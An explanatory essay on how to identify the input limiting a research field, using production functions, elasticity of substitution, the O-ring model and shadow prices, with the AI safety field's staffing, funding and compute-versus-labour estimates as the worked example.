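# Finding the input that limits a research field: complementary inputs and shadow prices, with AI safety as the example

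## What it means for an input to limit a research field

A research field uses people's time, supervision, computing power and money to produce results. An input limits the field at a given time if a little more of it would produce additional results, while a little more of any other input would produce few or none. Economists developed the vocabulary for describing such limits by studying farms and factories, and most of it applies to research.

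The question comes up when someone has to decide whether to contribute work or money. A software engineer who worries about the risks of advanced AI can quit and join a research group, or keep the job and donate part of the salary so that the group can hire someone else. The second option is called "earning to give". In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists it as a way to help, alongside technical research, policy work, operations and grantmaking. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a wiki entry on the forum of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, links to a March 2026 post about a dentist who donates $80,000 a year. The post suggests that the average person working directly on AI risk may contribute much less than the dentist.

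A funder faces the same problem when deciding what to pay for. A million dollars might fund several junior researchers for a year, a few experienced people to supervise the existing juniors, or computing time for experiments that are waiting to run. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, routinely makes such choices. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says it encourages the groups it funds to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Which purchase is best, and whether the dentist does more than the researcher, depends on what the field already has and lacks.

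### The basic terms

An *input* is anything a field uses to produce research, such as an hour of a researcher's time or an hour on a computer cluster. The field's *output* is the findings and methods it produces that other people can use. These are harder to count than loaves of bread, so a bakery is a better first example.

Suppose a baker has four hours to work, 12 kilograms of flour and one oven that bakes four loaves an hour. Each loaf takes half a kilogram of flour and ten minutes of the baker's time.

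| Input | Available | Enough for | Left over after 16 loaves | Extra loaves from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 12 kg | 24 loaves | 4 kg | 0 per kg |
| Baker's time | 4 hours | 24 loaves | 80 minutes | 0 per hour |
| Oven time | 4 hours | 16 loaves | none | 4 per hour |

The most loaves the bakery can make from F kilograms of flour, B hours of the baker's time and V hours of oven time is the smallest of 2F, 6B and 4V. This rule is a *production function*, which gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. On this Saturday the three numbers are 24, 24 and 16, so the bakery makes 16 loaves.

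The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the others held fixed. An extra hour in a neighbour's oven yields four more loaves, while an extra kilogram of flour yields none. Oven time is therefore a *binding constraint*, meaning that relaxing it slightly would raise output. The spare flour and the baker's 80 idle minutes are *slack*, the amount of an input left unused under the best available plan. Adding oven time can change which inputs are binding and which are slack. With two extra oven-hours the bakery makes 24 loaves, and a third would add none because the flour and the baker's time have both run out.

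Few research groups need their inputs in such rigid proportions. A team short of computing power can run smaller experiments, and a team short of supervisors can give junior researchers less guidance and accept more mistakes. Most inputs then have a positive marginal product, and the useful question is which input has the largest.

Arguments about what a field needs often confuse three claims: that an input is important, that it is expensive, and that adding more of it would raise output most. Only the third helps anyone decide what to add. In the bakery, flour is important because there is no bread without it, but that gives the baker no reason to buy more. The baker's time is expensive, and may be the largest cost of the morning, but 80 minutes of it go unused. One more hour of oven time would raise output most. Similarly, senior scientists might be responsible for nearly everything a research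 field has achieved, and be paid accordingly, yet the field might still gain more next year from a larger computing budget.

"One more unit" also means different things for different inputs, so an extra hour of oven time can't be compared directly with an extra kilogram of flour. Choosing between purchases requires dividing each input's marginal product by its unit cost. An input with no marginal product is therefore a bad buy even at a low price. If the neighbour charges $8 for an hour of oven time that yields four more loaves, each extra loaf costs $2. Similarly, a supervisor who costs three times as much as a junior researcher but adds five times as much to the group's output is the better buy.

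### Why money differs from the other inputs

Money appears on most lists of inputs, but it produces nothing directly. Its marginal product is that of whatever it buys, allowing for how long the purchase takes. If a neighbour's oven is free on Saturday morning, $8 of oven time gets the baker four more loaves that day. If the oven is free only on Monday, the same $8 adds no loaves on Saturday, however badly the bakery needs oven time.

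*Constraints on effective altruism* illustrates this with two imaginary organisations, each with ten staff, that want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, which barely covers its current costs, and has had to turn away several good people who applied unprompted. The entry calls A more "talent constrained" and B more "funding constrained", terms that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had discussed in 2015, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Another million dollars would let B hire almost at once, but it wouldn't help A until a suitable person turned up, unless higher pay attracted one. In that case, money could buy the missing input, and A had been offering too little.

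How quickly an input can be increased matters as much as its price. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety research. Staffing an institute takes much longer. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving concludes that resources they receive today are worth more than resources they receive in two years.

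Sometimes a funder has money, but the project it would fund does not exist yet. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), many of its best grants began with staff recruiting a founder or more or less incubating an organisation. The eventual grants were far better than the funder's minimum standard required, but before the founder arrived, an extra dollar for the project would have achieved close to nothing.

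According to the letter, the funder has also traditionally tried to shift money between funds until another dollar would do roughly the same amount of good in any of them. If a funder could do this perfectly and instantly across every input a field uses, no input would stay a better buy than the rest for long. A lasting shortage therefore suggests that something stops money from reaching the scarce input. For example, the input may take years to train, nobody may sell it, or the people who hold the money may not have noticed the shortage.

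### AI safety as a worked case

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Its work divides roughly into technical research on the systems and non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy. AI companies, nonprofits, university groups and government bodies do most of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the AI companies that run their own safety teams. The nonprofits include METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may not be trustworthy. The government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

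The field's main inputs are these:

- researcher time, from newcomers and from people who can run a project alone;
- supervision, meaning the hours that experienced researchers and research managers spend choosing projects and correcting other people's work;
- computing power, to train and run the models under study;
- management and operations staff, who hire, budget and keep an organisation running;
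- founders able to start new organisations;
- grantmakers' time, since somebody has to find and judge each project before a foundation pays for it;
- research directions, or problems posed well enough that a new person can make progress on them;
- money, which buys some of the others quickly and some hardly at all.

Nobody knows how many people work in the field. The most detailed count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, up from about 400 in 2022. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the relevant staff of each from its website. One reader pointed out that this method counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses academics who do the same work under another label. Another, who works at the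 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff counted for that centre belonged on the list. The list also includes one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

Later estimates are higher. In May 2026 the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch extended McAleese's growth curve and got about 1,400. He was commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that even 1,400 was probably too low, because the original count had missed company staff and academics. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives 80,000 Hours' own estimate of "only a few thousand people", but that estimate covers a wider group, everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI.

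The company figures depend heavily on how "safety" is defined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, suggested that the people making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4%. OpenAI accounts for around 200 of them, but McAleese's lists have 25 people there. Six months of hiring could explain part of this eightfold gap, but surely not most of it. McAleese looked for teams working full-time on fairly specific problems, whereas "safety" at a company that serves hundreds of millions of users can also include filtering abusive requests and protecting children. Mentat itself complains that the column's figure comes without a definition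 of the term. The 1,100 is best read as a minimum for people at organisations that clearly belong to the field, and a total of two or three thousand would not be surprising.

The philanthropic money is easier to trace, and much of it comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Early in 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving, and that organisations eligible for this money often got 80% of their funding from it.

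"More than half" remains a fair summary of more recent figures, though new donors may change it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving at $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the total for the funders it lists, and at an expected $1 billion in 2026, about 54%. The apparent fall may not be real, because the 2025 total leaves out at least one funder that was already active, and several of the other 2026 entries are targets or guesses. These include $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which has yet to publish a list of its AI grants. Coefficient Giving's share also isn't the same as Good Ventures' share. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from other donors. But Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing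 Fund, which Manifund lists separately.

The share applies only to philanthropy. AI companies pay their own safety teams and governments pay for their institutes, so a large part of the field would carry on if Good Ventures stopped giving. Among nonprofits, the concentration also makes a dollar's value depend on who gives it. Todd observed that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, and that many think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear under the influence of an American funder. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any single source. For a group that keeps to such a limit, a dollar from another donor can allow it to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

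## How complementary inputs change the value of each one

Most research inputs can partly replace one another, unlike the baker's flour and oven time. The easier it is to swap one input for another, the less a shortage of either one matters.

### The constant-elasticity function

Economists often describe substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, according to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. With L researchers and K units of computing power, output is

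Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input counts. The exponent r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert r into the *elasticity of substitution*, s = 1/(1 − r), which is easier to interpret. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio in which it uses them by s%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory with s = 0.5 raises its computing power per researcher by about 5%, and one with s = 2 raises it by about 20%.

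Three values of s give functions with their own names:

- At s = 0, output is the smaller of L and K. This is the Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief, and it describes fixed proportions. The bakery works this way.
- At s = 1, output is L^a × K^(1 − a). This is the Cobb-Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas. A 1% increase in L always raises output by about a%, however much K there is.
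- When s is infinite, output is aL + (1 − a)K. The inputs are perfect substitutes, and only their weighted total matters.

Differentiating the function gives the marginal products. One more researcher adds aL^(r − 1) × Y^(1 − r), and one more unit of computing power adds (1 − a)K^(r − 1) × Y^(1 − r). Dividing the first by the second removes Y and leaves a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^(1 − r). Since 1 − r equals 1/s, the ratio is (K/L)^(1/s) when a = 1/2.

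If a field has 4 units of computing power per researcher, one more researcher is worth as much as 4 more units of computing power when s = 1, 16 when s = 0.5, and 2 when s = 2.

### Doubling one input

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 400 units of computing power, so researchers are the scarce input. The two inputs have equal weights (a = 1/2), which means an extra researcher and an extra unit of computing power would be worth the same if the field had equal numbers of both.

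| Elasticity of substitution | Output now | Gain from doubling researchers | Gain from doubling computing power | Units of computing power worth one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 100 | 100% | 0% | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 160 | 67% | 11% | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 200 | 41% | 41% | 4 |
| 2 | 225 | about 30% | about 63% | 2 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 250 | 20% | 80% | 1 |

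At s = 0.5, for example, r is −1, and output with 100 researchers is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/400), or 160. Doubling the researchers to 200 raises output to 1/(0.5/200 + 0.5/400), or about 267, an increase of 67%.

Which input the field should double depends on how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, as well as on which is scarcer. Doubling the researchers achieves much more when substitution is hard, but doubling the computing power achieves more when it is easy. Doubling the computing power adds 400 units, each nearly as useful as a researcher in the easy case, while doubling the researchers adds only 100 people.

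The two doublings also differ in cost. Suppose a researcher costs five times as much as a unit of computing power. At s = 0.5, each researcher is worth 16 units of computing power, so the next dollar should go to researchers. At s = 1, researchers are just as scarce but each is worth only four units, so the next dollar should go to computing power. Spending should go first to the scarce input only if substitution is hard enough to outweigh the difference in price.

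An elasticity below one also limits how far adding more of the plentiful input can raise output. At s = 0.5, unlimited computing power would raise the field's output from 160 to no more than 200. At s = 1 or above, there is no such limit. Inputs with an elasticity below one are *strong complements*.

The ceiling depends heavily on the exact elasticity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Suppose AI systems can do half of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most twofold at an elasticity of zero, because the humans can move to the other half and do twice as much of it. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about sixfold. At 0.83, the top of the range Tadepalli considers, it is about 59-fold. All of these values describe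 strong complements, so knowing only that the elasticity is below one doesn't tell us how high the ceiling is.

### Two meanings of "complement"

Economists also use "complement" in a weaker sense: two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. This sense goes back to Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used it to study how firms organise themselves.

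CES inputs pass this test at any elasticity between zero and infinity. Even at s = 2, doubling the computing power in the example raises a researcher's marginal product from 0.75 to 0.96. Doubling both inputs also adds more output than the two separate doublings combined. Doubling researchers alone adds 66 units and doubling computing power alone adds 141, for a total of about 208, while doubling both adds 225.

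The test for strong complements is harder because it multiplies the inputs' separate growth factors instead of adding their gains. Inputs pass if increasing both multiplies output by more than that product. At s = 0.5, doubling researchers multiplies output by 1.67 and doubling computing power multiplies it by 1.11, for a product of 1.85. Doubling both multiplies output by 2, so the inputs reinforce each other even in percentage terms. At s = 2, the product is about 2.11, so the inputs fail the test. Under Cobb-Douglas it is exactly 2, so the inputs are complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense but not strong complements.

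People often argue for buying more of whichever input is scarce because "researchers and computing power are complements." In the weaker sense, this is almost always true, and it is consistent with every row of the table between the two extremes. The case for buying more of the scarce input is strong only when the elasticity is well below one, and even then the price matters.

Some inputs fail even the weaker test, because they do the same job. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave stuck AI agents extra computation, information or feedback, separately and in pairs. Of the 36 interactions measured, 21 were significantly negative and none was significantly positive, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis that computation would make information and feedback more valuable. For instance, a plan and a test report tended to rescue the agent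 from the same failures, so having both helped less than the sum of their separate benefits.

An AI agent working on one task is very different from a research field, but the same thing could easily happen with people. For example, two supervisors may catch the same mistakes. The CES function above can't represent this, because in it more of one input never lowers the marginal product of the other. It also leaves out thresholds, such as the smallest team that can produce anything.

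### The O-ring model and research teams

So far we have treated researchers as interchangeable. In 1993 Michael Kremer published the O-ring model, in which the quality of each person's work matters more than the number of people. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly every other part worked.

In Kremer's model, making a product takes several tasks. Each worker has a quality between 0 and 1, which can be read as the chance of doing a task without ruining the product. Expected output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. Suppose a research project has five steps: choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the code, analysing the results and writing them up. If each step goes right 90% of the time, the project succeeds 59% of the time. If one step goes right only half the time, the success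 rate falls to 33%.

An improvement of a given size helps most at the weak step. Raising that step from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the project's chance of success from 33% to 39%, while perfecting one of the strong steps lifts it only to 36%. Improving a strong step still helps, so the model is less extreme than fixed proportions. It is closer to Cobb-Douglas, since a 10% proportional improvement in any step raises expected output by 10%.

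A good worker is also worth more alongside other good workers. Suppose there are two research leads and two engineers, and in each role one person has a 0.9 chance of doing their part well and the other has a 0.5 chance. A project succeeds only if both its lead and its engineer do their part well. Pairing the best with the best gives an expected 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 successful projects. Mixing the pairs gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The model therefore predicts that strong people will end up working together. It also suggests that an excellent supervisor may achieve more in a good group than in a struggling one, unless supervision is the struggling group's only problem.

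More people are a poor substitute for better people in such a team. Tadepalli makes a related objection to models that measure research effort in interchangeable units. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

However, people can catch many research mistakes and try again, which they can't do when a seal fails on a rocket. Two independent attempts at a step that works half the time will produce at least one success 75% of the time, which is enough if someone can recognise which attempt worked. More people or more patience can then make up for lower quality. Kremer's model probably fits best where a mistake stays hidden until the end, as when a team spends a year on a question that turns out not to matter. It fits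 less well where checking is quick, as when an automatic test finds a bug in minutes. Kremer wanted to explain differences in income between countries, so applying his model to research teams is only an analogy.

### Estimating the elasticity from prices

In AI research, labour and computing power are the pair of inputs that has attracted most attention, because of a dispute about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves by doing AI research. If the two inputs are strong complements, a huge supply of AI systems doing research would soon lack the computing power to run more experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other. People on both sides had to use figures from other parts of the economy, such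 as manufacturing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity directly, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Beforehand, they thought it could be high or low. More labour can replace experiments if people design and choose them better or learn enough from small ones, but ideas may eventually need an expensive test that thought can't replace.

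Their method starts from the ratio of marginal products. A company that minimises costs hires researchers and buys computing power until the ratio of their marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. Otherwise it could save money by swapping some of one for the other. Taking logarithms of that condition gives

ln(K/L) = s × ln(wage / price of computing power) + a constant

The elasticity is then the slope of a line fitted to data on prices and quantities. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, and companies respond by using four times as much of it per employee, s is 2. If they use only 41% more, s is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

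Good data were hard to find. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and included operations and product staff as well as researchers. Wages came from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of computing power on the rental rates of the chips each company had probably been using.

They had no direct figures for research computing, the computing power a company uses for experiments, so they estimated how much each company had used to train its notable models and took a third of that. They took the fraction from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year.

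The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. That estimate implies that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the second input, total research computing, with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments near the size of a company's best model. If the largest model becomes ten times bigger, the same research computing is enough for only a tenth as many experiments at that scale. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, which suggests something close to fixed proportions. The standard error was 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for uncertainty in the data.

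Spending patterns explain the reversal. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so its growing share of spending means that companies bought far more of it, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, so a growing share of spending on experiments means that companies kept paying for them despite the price, as they would if labour could not replace them.

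### Which estimate to believe

Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both estimates. They point out that the data for the first are better. But if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

The second estimate has a more basic weakness. Research computing is always a third of training computing in Whitfill and Wu's data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. In effect, the regression only measures how headcount moved with relative prices, after accounting for the growth of training computing. This version explains 98% of the variation, but that is weak evidence for the estimate because training computing appears on both sides of the equation.

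The data also cover only four companies, and the analysis treats all workers as equally skilled. Prices and quantities may also move together for reasons unrelated to substitution. For instance, better research tools could raise both researchers' pay and the computing power each of them uses. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using only the part of the price changes that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. The estimates became 2.77 and 0.13, so this problem probably doesn't explain the result.

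They also describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, which seems too generous in one case. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the estimate for total computing fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The new estimate is below one, though not clearly different from one. Whether labour and total computing power are easy substitutes therefore depends partly on how one calculates the price of computing power.

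The contrast between the two versions is still useful because it shows that "computing power" is not one input. A safety researcher who studies the inner workings of small models can replace a large experiment with several small ones and some thought. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method still works on the largest models may have to run it on one. These two researchers could face very different elasticities, even at the same workplace. Whitfill and Wu's data come from companies trying to make AI more capable, so neither figure should be applied to AI safety as a whole.

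### What a negative estimate can mean

In theory, the elasticity can't be below zero for a company that minimises costs. Taken literally, −0.10 would mean that companies used slightly more researchers per experiment when researchers became more expensive relative to experiments.

The simplest explanation for the estimate of −0.10 is chance. If the true elasticity is zero or slightly above, a noisy method will sometimes give a negative estimate, and −0.10 is well within the margin of error. Even with the larger standard error, the range of plausible values stops at about 0.7. So if the second version is right, labour and near-frontier experiments are probably strong complements.

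A negative estimate can also be a sign that the method's assumptions are wrong. Companies may not have been able to buy all the chips or hire all the people they wanted at the prices in the data. They may have hired ahead of expected growth instead of responding to that year's wages. Or the inputs may be badly measured, which is a serious possibility when one of them is constant by construction. A larger sample would reduce random error but wouldn't fix any of these problems.

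Negative estimates should still be kept, because an average of only the estimates that err upwards will be too high. The Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* plots published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the wider economy, and finds far fewer zero and negative values than chance alone should produce, apparently because researchers tend not to report them.

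In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The mean was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of one. After they corrected for selective publication and two problems of method, it fell to 0.3. Anyone who assumes an elasticity of about one for a research field, based on the rest of the economy, is probably assuming more substitution than the evidence supports.

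### Other evidence on AI research

A method that doesn't rely on prices gives an answer in between. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's performance with that of others from about the same time, and related the differences to the computing power used and the team's skills, which they inferred from its members' publications. Their estimates of the elasticity cluster tightly around one, but their approximation is accurate only for values near one, so it might not reveal an elasticity far from that. Both tasks they studied also had plenty of good data.

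Other researchers assume Cobb-Douglas from the start and usually set the exponent on computing power equal to its share of spending, which is correct if producers minimise costs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, take 0.20 from payroll figures for American research and development organisations. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take about 0.67 from rough estimates of spending at AI companies. Doubling computing power raises output by about 15% with the lower figure and 59% with the higher one, so even people who agree on the elasticity of substitution can disagree about the effect by a factor of four.

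We could learn more from experiments than from further analysis of company accounts. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing their progress. In a related experiment, *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well the AI model Opus 5.0 chose and interpreted experiments. The model's score was a "compute multiplier", which measures how far good choices stretch a given amount of computing power. Across four settings, the score rose with the amount of thinking the model did. In one setting, the model had to produce 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, before it could sit idle during an experiment. Extra thought can therefore make up for some missing experiments, so these tasks don't require the two in strictly fixed proportions. The result doesn't show that the elasticity is above one, since extra labour has some value at any elasticity above zero.

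*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's 2025 findings "inconclusive". It proposes that AI companies give their teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive, it also suggests using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

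The test for strong complements works directly on the managers' answers. Suppose a manager expects 40% more progress from twice the researchers, 50% more from twice the computing power and 130% more from both. The separate factors multiply to 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1, which is less than the 2.3 expected from doubling both, so the manager is describing strong complements. If the manager had expected only 100% more from both, they would have been describing inputs that replace each other fairly easily.

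## Shadow prices and the marginal value of researchers, supervisors and money

Most research inputs have more than one use. An experienced researcher can supervise juniors or work alone, and a grant can fund either. The value of one more experienced researcher therefore depends on how people in the field would rearrange their work after that person arrived.

Economists measure this value with a *shadow price*, which is the gain in the objective from relaxing a limit by one unit, whether or not anyone pays that amount. In the late 1930s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was working out how a factory could combine its resources to produce as much as possible. Shadow prices were a by-product of the calculation, according to the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics, which Kantorovich shared with Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality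 and Their Uses*, recounts that Kantorovich's 1939 booklet remained unknown in the West for about twenty years. Meanwhile, George Dantzig and others developed the same method for the US Air Force's scheduling problems, under the name "linear programming".

### A field with three limits

Suppose a field has 400 junior researchers, 60 seniors and $60 million to spend this year. It can run two kinds of project:

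| | Juniors | Seniors | Money | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised project | 1 | 0.25 | $0.2m | 1 |
| Independent senior project | 0 | 1 | $0.5m | 3 |
| Available | 400 | 60 | $60m | |

The money pays for juniors' salaries, computing power and other running costs. A separate budget already covers the salaries of the 60 seniors. The example is limited to a single year, so it doesn't account for juniors becoming seniors later.

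If the field runs x supervised projects and y independent ones, it wants to make x + 3y as large as possible while staying within its limits:

- x ≤ 400 (juniors)
- 0.25x + y ≤ 60 (seniors)
- 0.2x + 0.5y ≤ 60 (money, in millions of dollars)

An independent project is worth three times as much as a supervised one, but it takes all of a senior's time, enough to supervise four juniors. If a supervised project is worth 1, a senior adds 4 by supervising and 3 by working alone. The best plan is therefore for all 60 seniors to supervise, which gives 240 projects with a total value of 240. This leaves 160 juniors without posts and $12 million unspent.

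One more senior could supervise four of the idle juniors, and the unspent money would cover their projects, so the shadow price of a senior is 4. One more junior would only join the 160 without a post, and one more dollar would only add to the unspent $12 million, so both have a shadow price of zero.

Juniors still matter, because without any of them the 60 seniors would all work alone and produce 180 instead of 240.

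A newcomer who does better work than the person who would otherwise have had the post adds the difference between their work. *Talent or Money?* applies this reasoning to organisations that are short of money. Someone who joins one takes a post that another applicant would have filled, whereas an organisation with money to spare gains an extra person. In the example, a shortage of supervision affects juniors in the same way as a shortage of money.

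### Lagrange multipliers

Trying out plans works when there are only two kinds of project. A more general method gives each input a price and looks for prices that make the limits worth respecting. Let u be the price of a junior, v the price of a senior and w the price of $1 million, none of them negative. Then add the value of any leftover inputs to the value of the projects:

L = x + 3y + u(400 − x) + v(60 − 0.25x − y) + w(60 − 0.2x − 0.5y)

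The prices u, v and w are called *Lagrange multipliers*. For any plan within the limits, the brackets are zero or positive, so L is at least the plan's value. The field therefore cannot achieve more than the highest possible L.

With u = 0, v = 4 and w = 0, the expression simplifies to L = 240 − y. No plan can be worth more than 240, and 240 supervised projects are worth exactly that, so this plan must be the best one. With 61 seniors, the same multipliers give L = 244 − y, and 244 supervised projects reach the new maximum. One more senior therefore adds 4 to the value of the best plan, which equals the multiplier on seniors, so that multiplier is their shadow price.

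The same result holds for smooth functions such as the CES function, where the multiplier is the derivative of the best attainable value with respect to the limit. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* gives a general proof. Relaxing a limit also changes the best plan, but this change has no first-order effect on that value, because small adjustments to an already optimal plan gain nothing.

For each input, the shadow price multiplied by the amount left over is zero, a rule called *complementary slackness*. In the example, the 160 spare juniors and the spare $12 million have a shadow price of zero. No seniors are left over, and their shadow price is positive.

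Koopmans's matching rules for projects are that, at the shadow prices, every kind of project in use breaks even and no available kind makes a profit. A senior is worth 4 here. A supervised project uses a quarter of a senior, worth 1, and produces 1, so it breaks even. An independent project uses a whole senior and produces 3, so it makes a loss.

A funder could apply the same test to a new kind of project. Suppose a project needs one junior, a tenth of a senior's time and $0.3 million, and is worth 0.5. It produces half as much as a supervised project and costs more, but the senior time it uses is worth only 0.4. The field should do some of these projects, since it currently has juniors and money to spare.

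Van Roy and Mason's *Duality* shows that the total value of a firm's resources, at their shadow prices, equals the most profit the firm can make with them. Here the 60 seniors, at 4 each, account for all 240, and the juniors account for none of it, even though they do most of the work. Shadow prices are therefore useful for deciding what to add next but a poor guide to who deserves credit.

### When money runs short too

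Each senior who supervises four projects needs $0.8 million in running costs, so $60 million is enough for 75 seniors. Beyond 75, an extra senior helps only if the field changes its mix of projects. Independent projects need less money per senior, so the field moves some seniors from supervision to their own research.

Suppose the field has 90 seniors and gains three more. It can drop 20 supervised projects, which frees five seniors and $4 million. The eight available seniors and the $4 million are exactly enough for eight independent projects. The field gains 24 from the new projects and loses 20 from the dropped ones, so the three additional seniors add 4 in total, or 1.33 each.

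An extra $3 million moves the mix the other way. The field can drop ten independent projects and run 40 more supervised ones with the same seniors. It gains 40 and loses 30, a net gain of 10, so each extra $1 million is worth 3.33.

| Seniors in the field | Binding limits | Value of one more senior | Value of $1m more | Value of one more junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | Seniors | 4 | 0 | 0 |
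| 75 to 120 | Seniors and money | 1.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| More than 120 | Money | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the middle range two inputs bind at once, so there is no single bottleneck. Inputs that bind together can differ greatly in value. In an example from Van Roy and Mason, a factory that makes cars and trucks is using all of its metal-stamping and engine-assembly capacity. One per cent more stamping capacity adds $681,000 to profit, while one per cent more engine-assembly capacity adds only $92,000.

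A shadow price holds only while the same limits bind, which they usually do after small changes but may not after large ones. A funder who used the shadow price of 4 per senior to estimate the effect of adding 40 seniors would expect a gain of 160. The actual gain from going from 60 seniors to 100 is about 93, because money starts to bind after the first 15 are added.

At exactly 75 seniors, gaining one adds 1.33, but losing one subtracts 4. The field is spending its whole budget, so losing $1 million would subtract 3.33, yet another $1 million would add nothing. In *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, Ho calls the values of gaining and losing a unit the buying and selling shadow prices. Ho warns that standard software can give misleading answers in such cases, which are common in real problems.

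Employers also have reason to value gaining and losing a person differently, because a hiring round brings costs, delays and risks that keeping an existing employee does not. In 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* pointed out that organisations would pay a lot to keep recent hires, but that this didn't make hiring their top priority.

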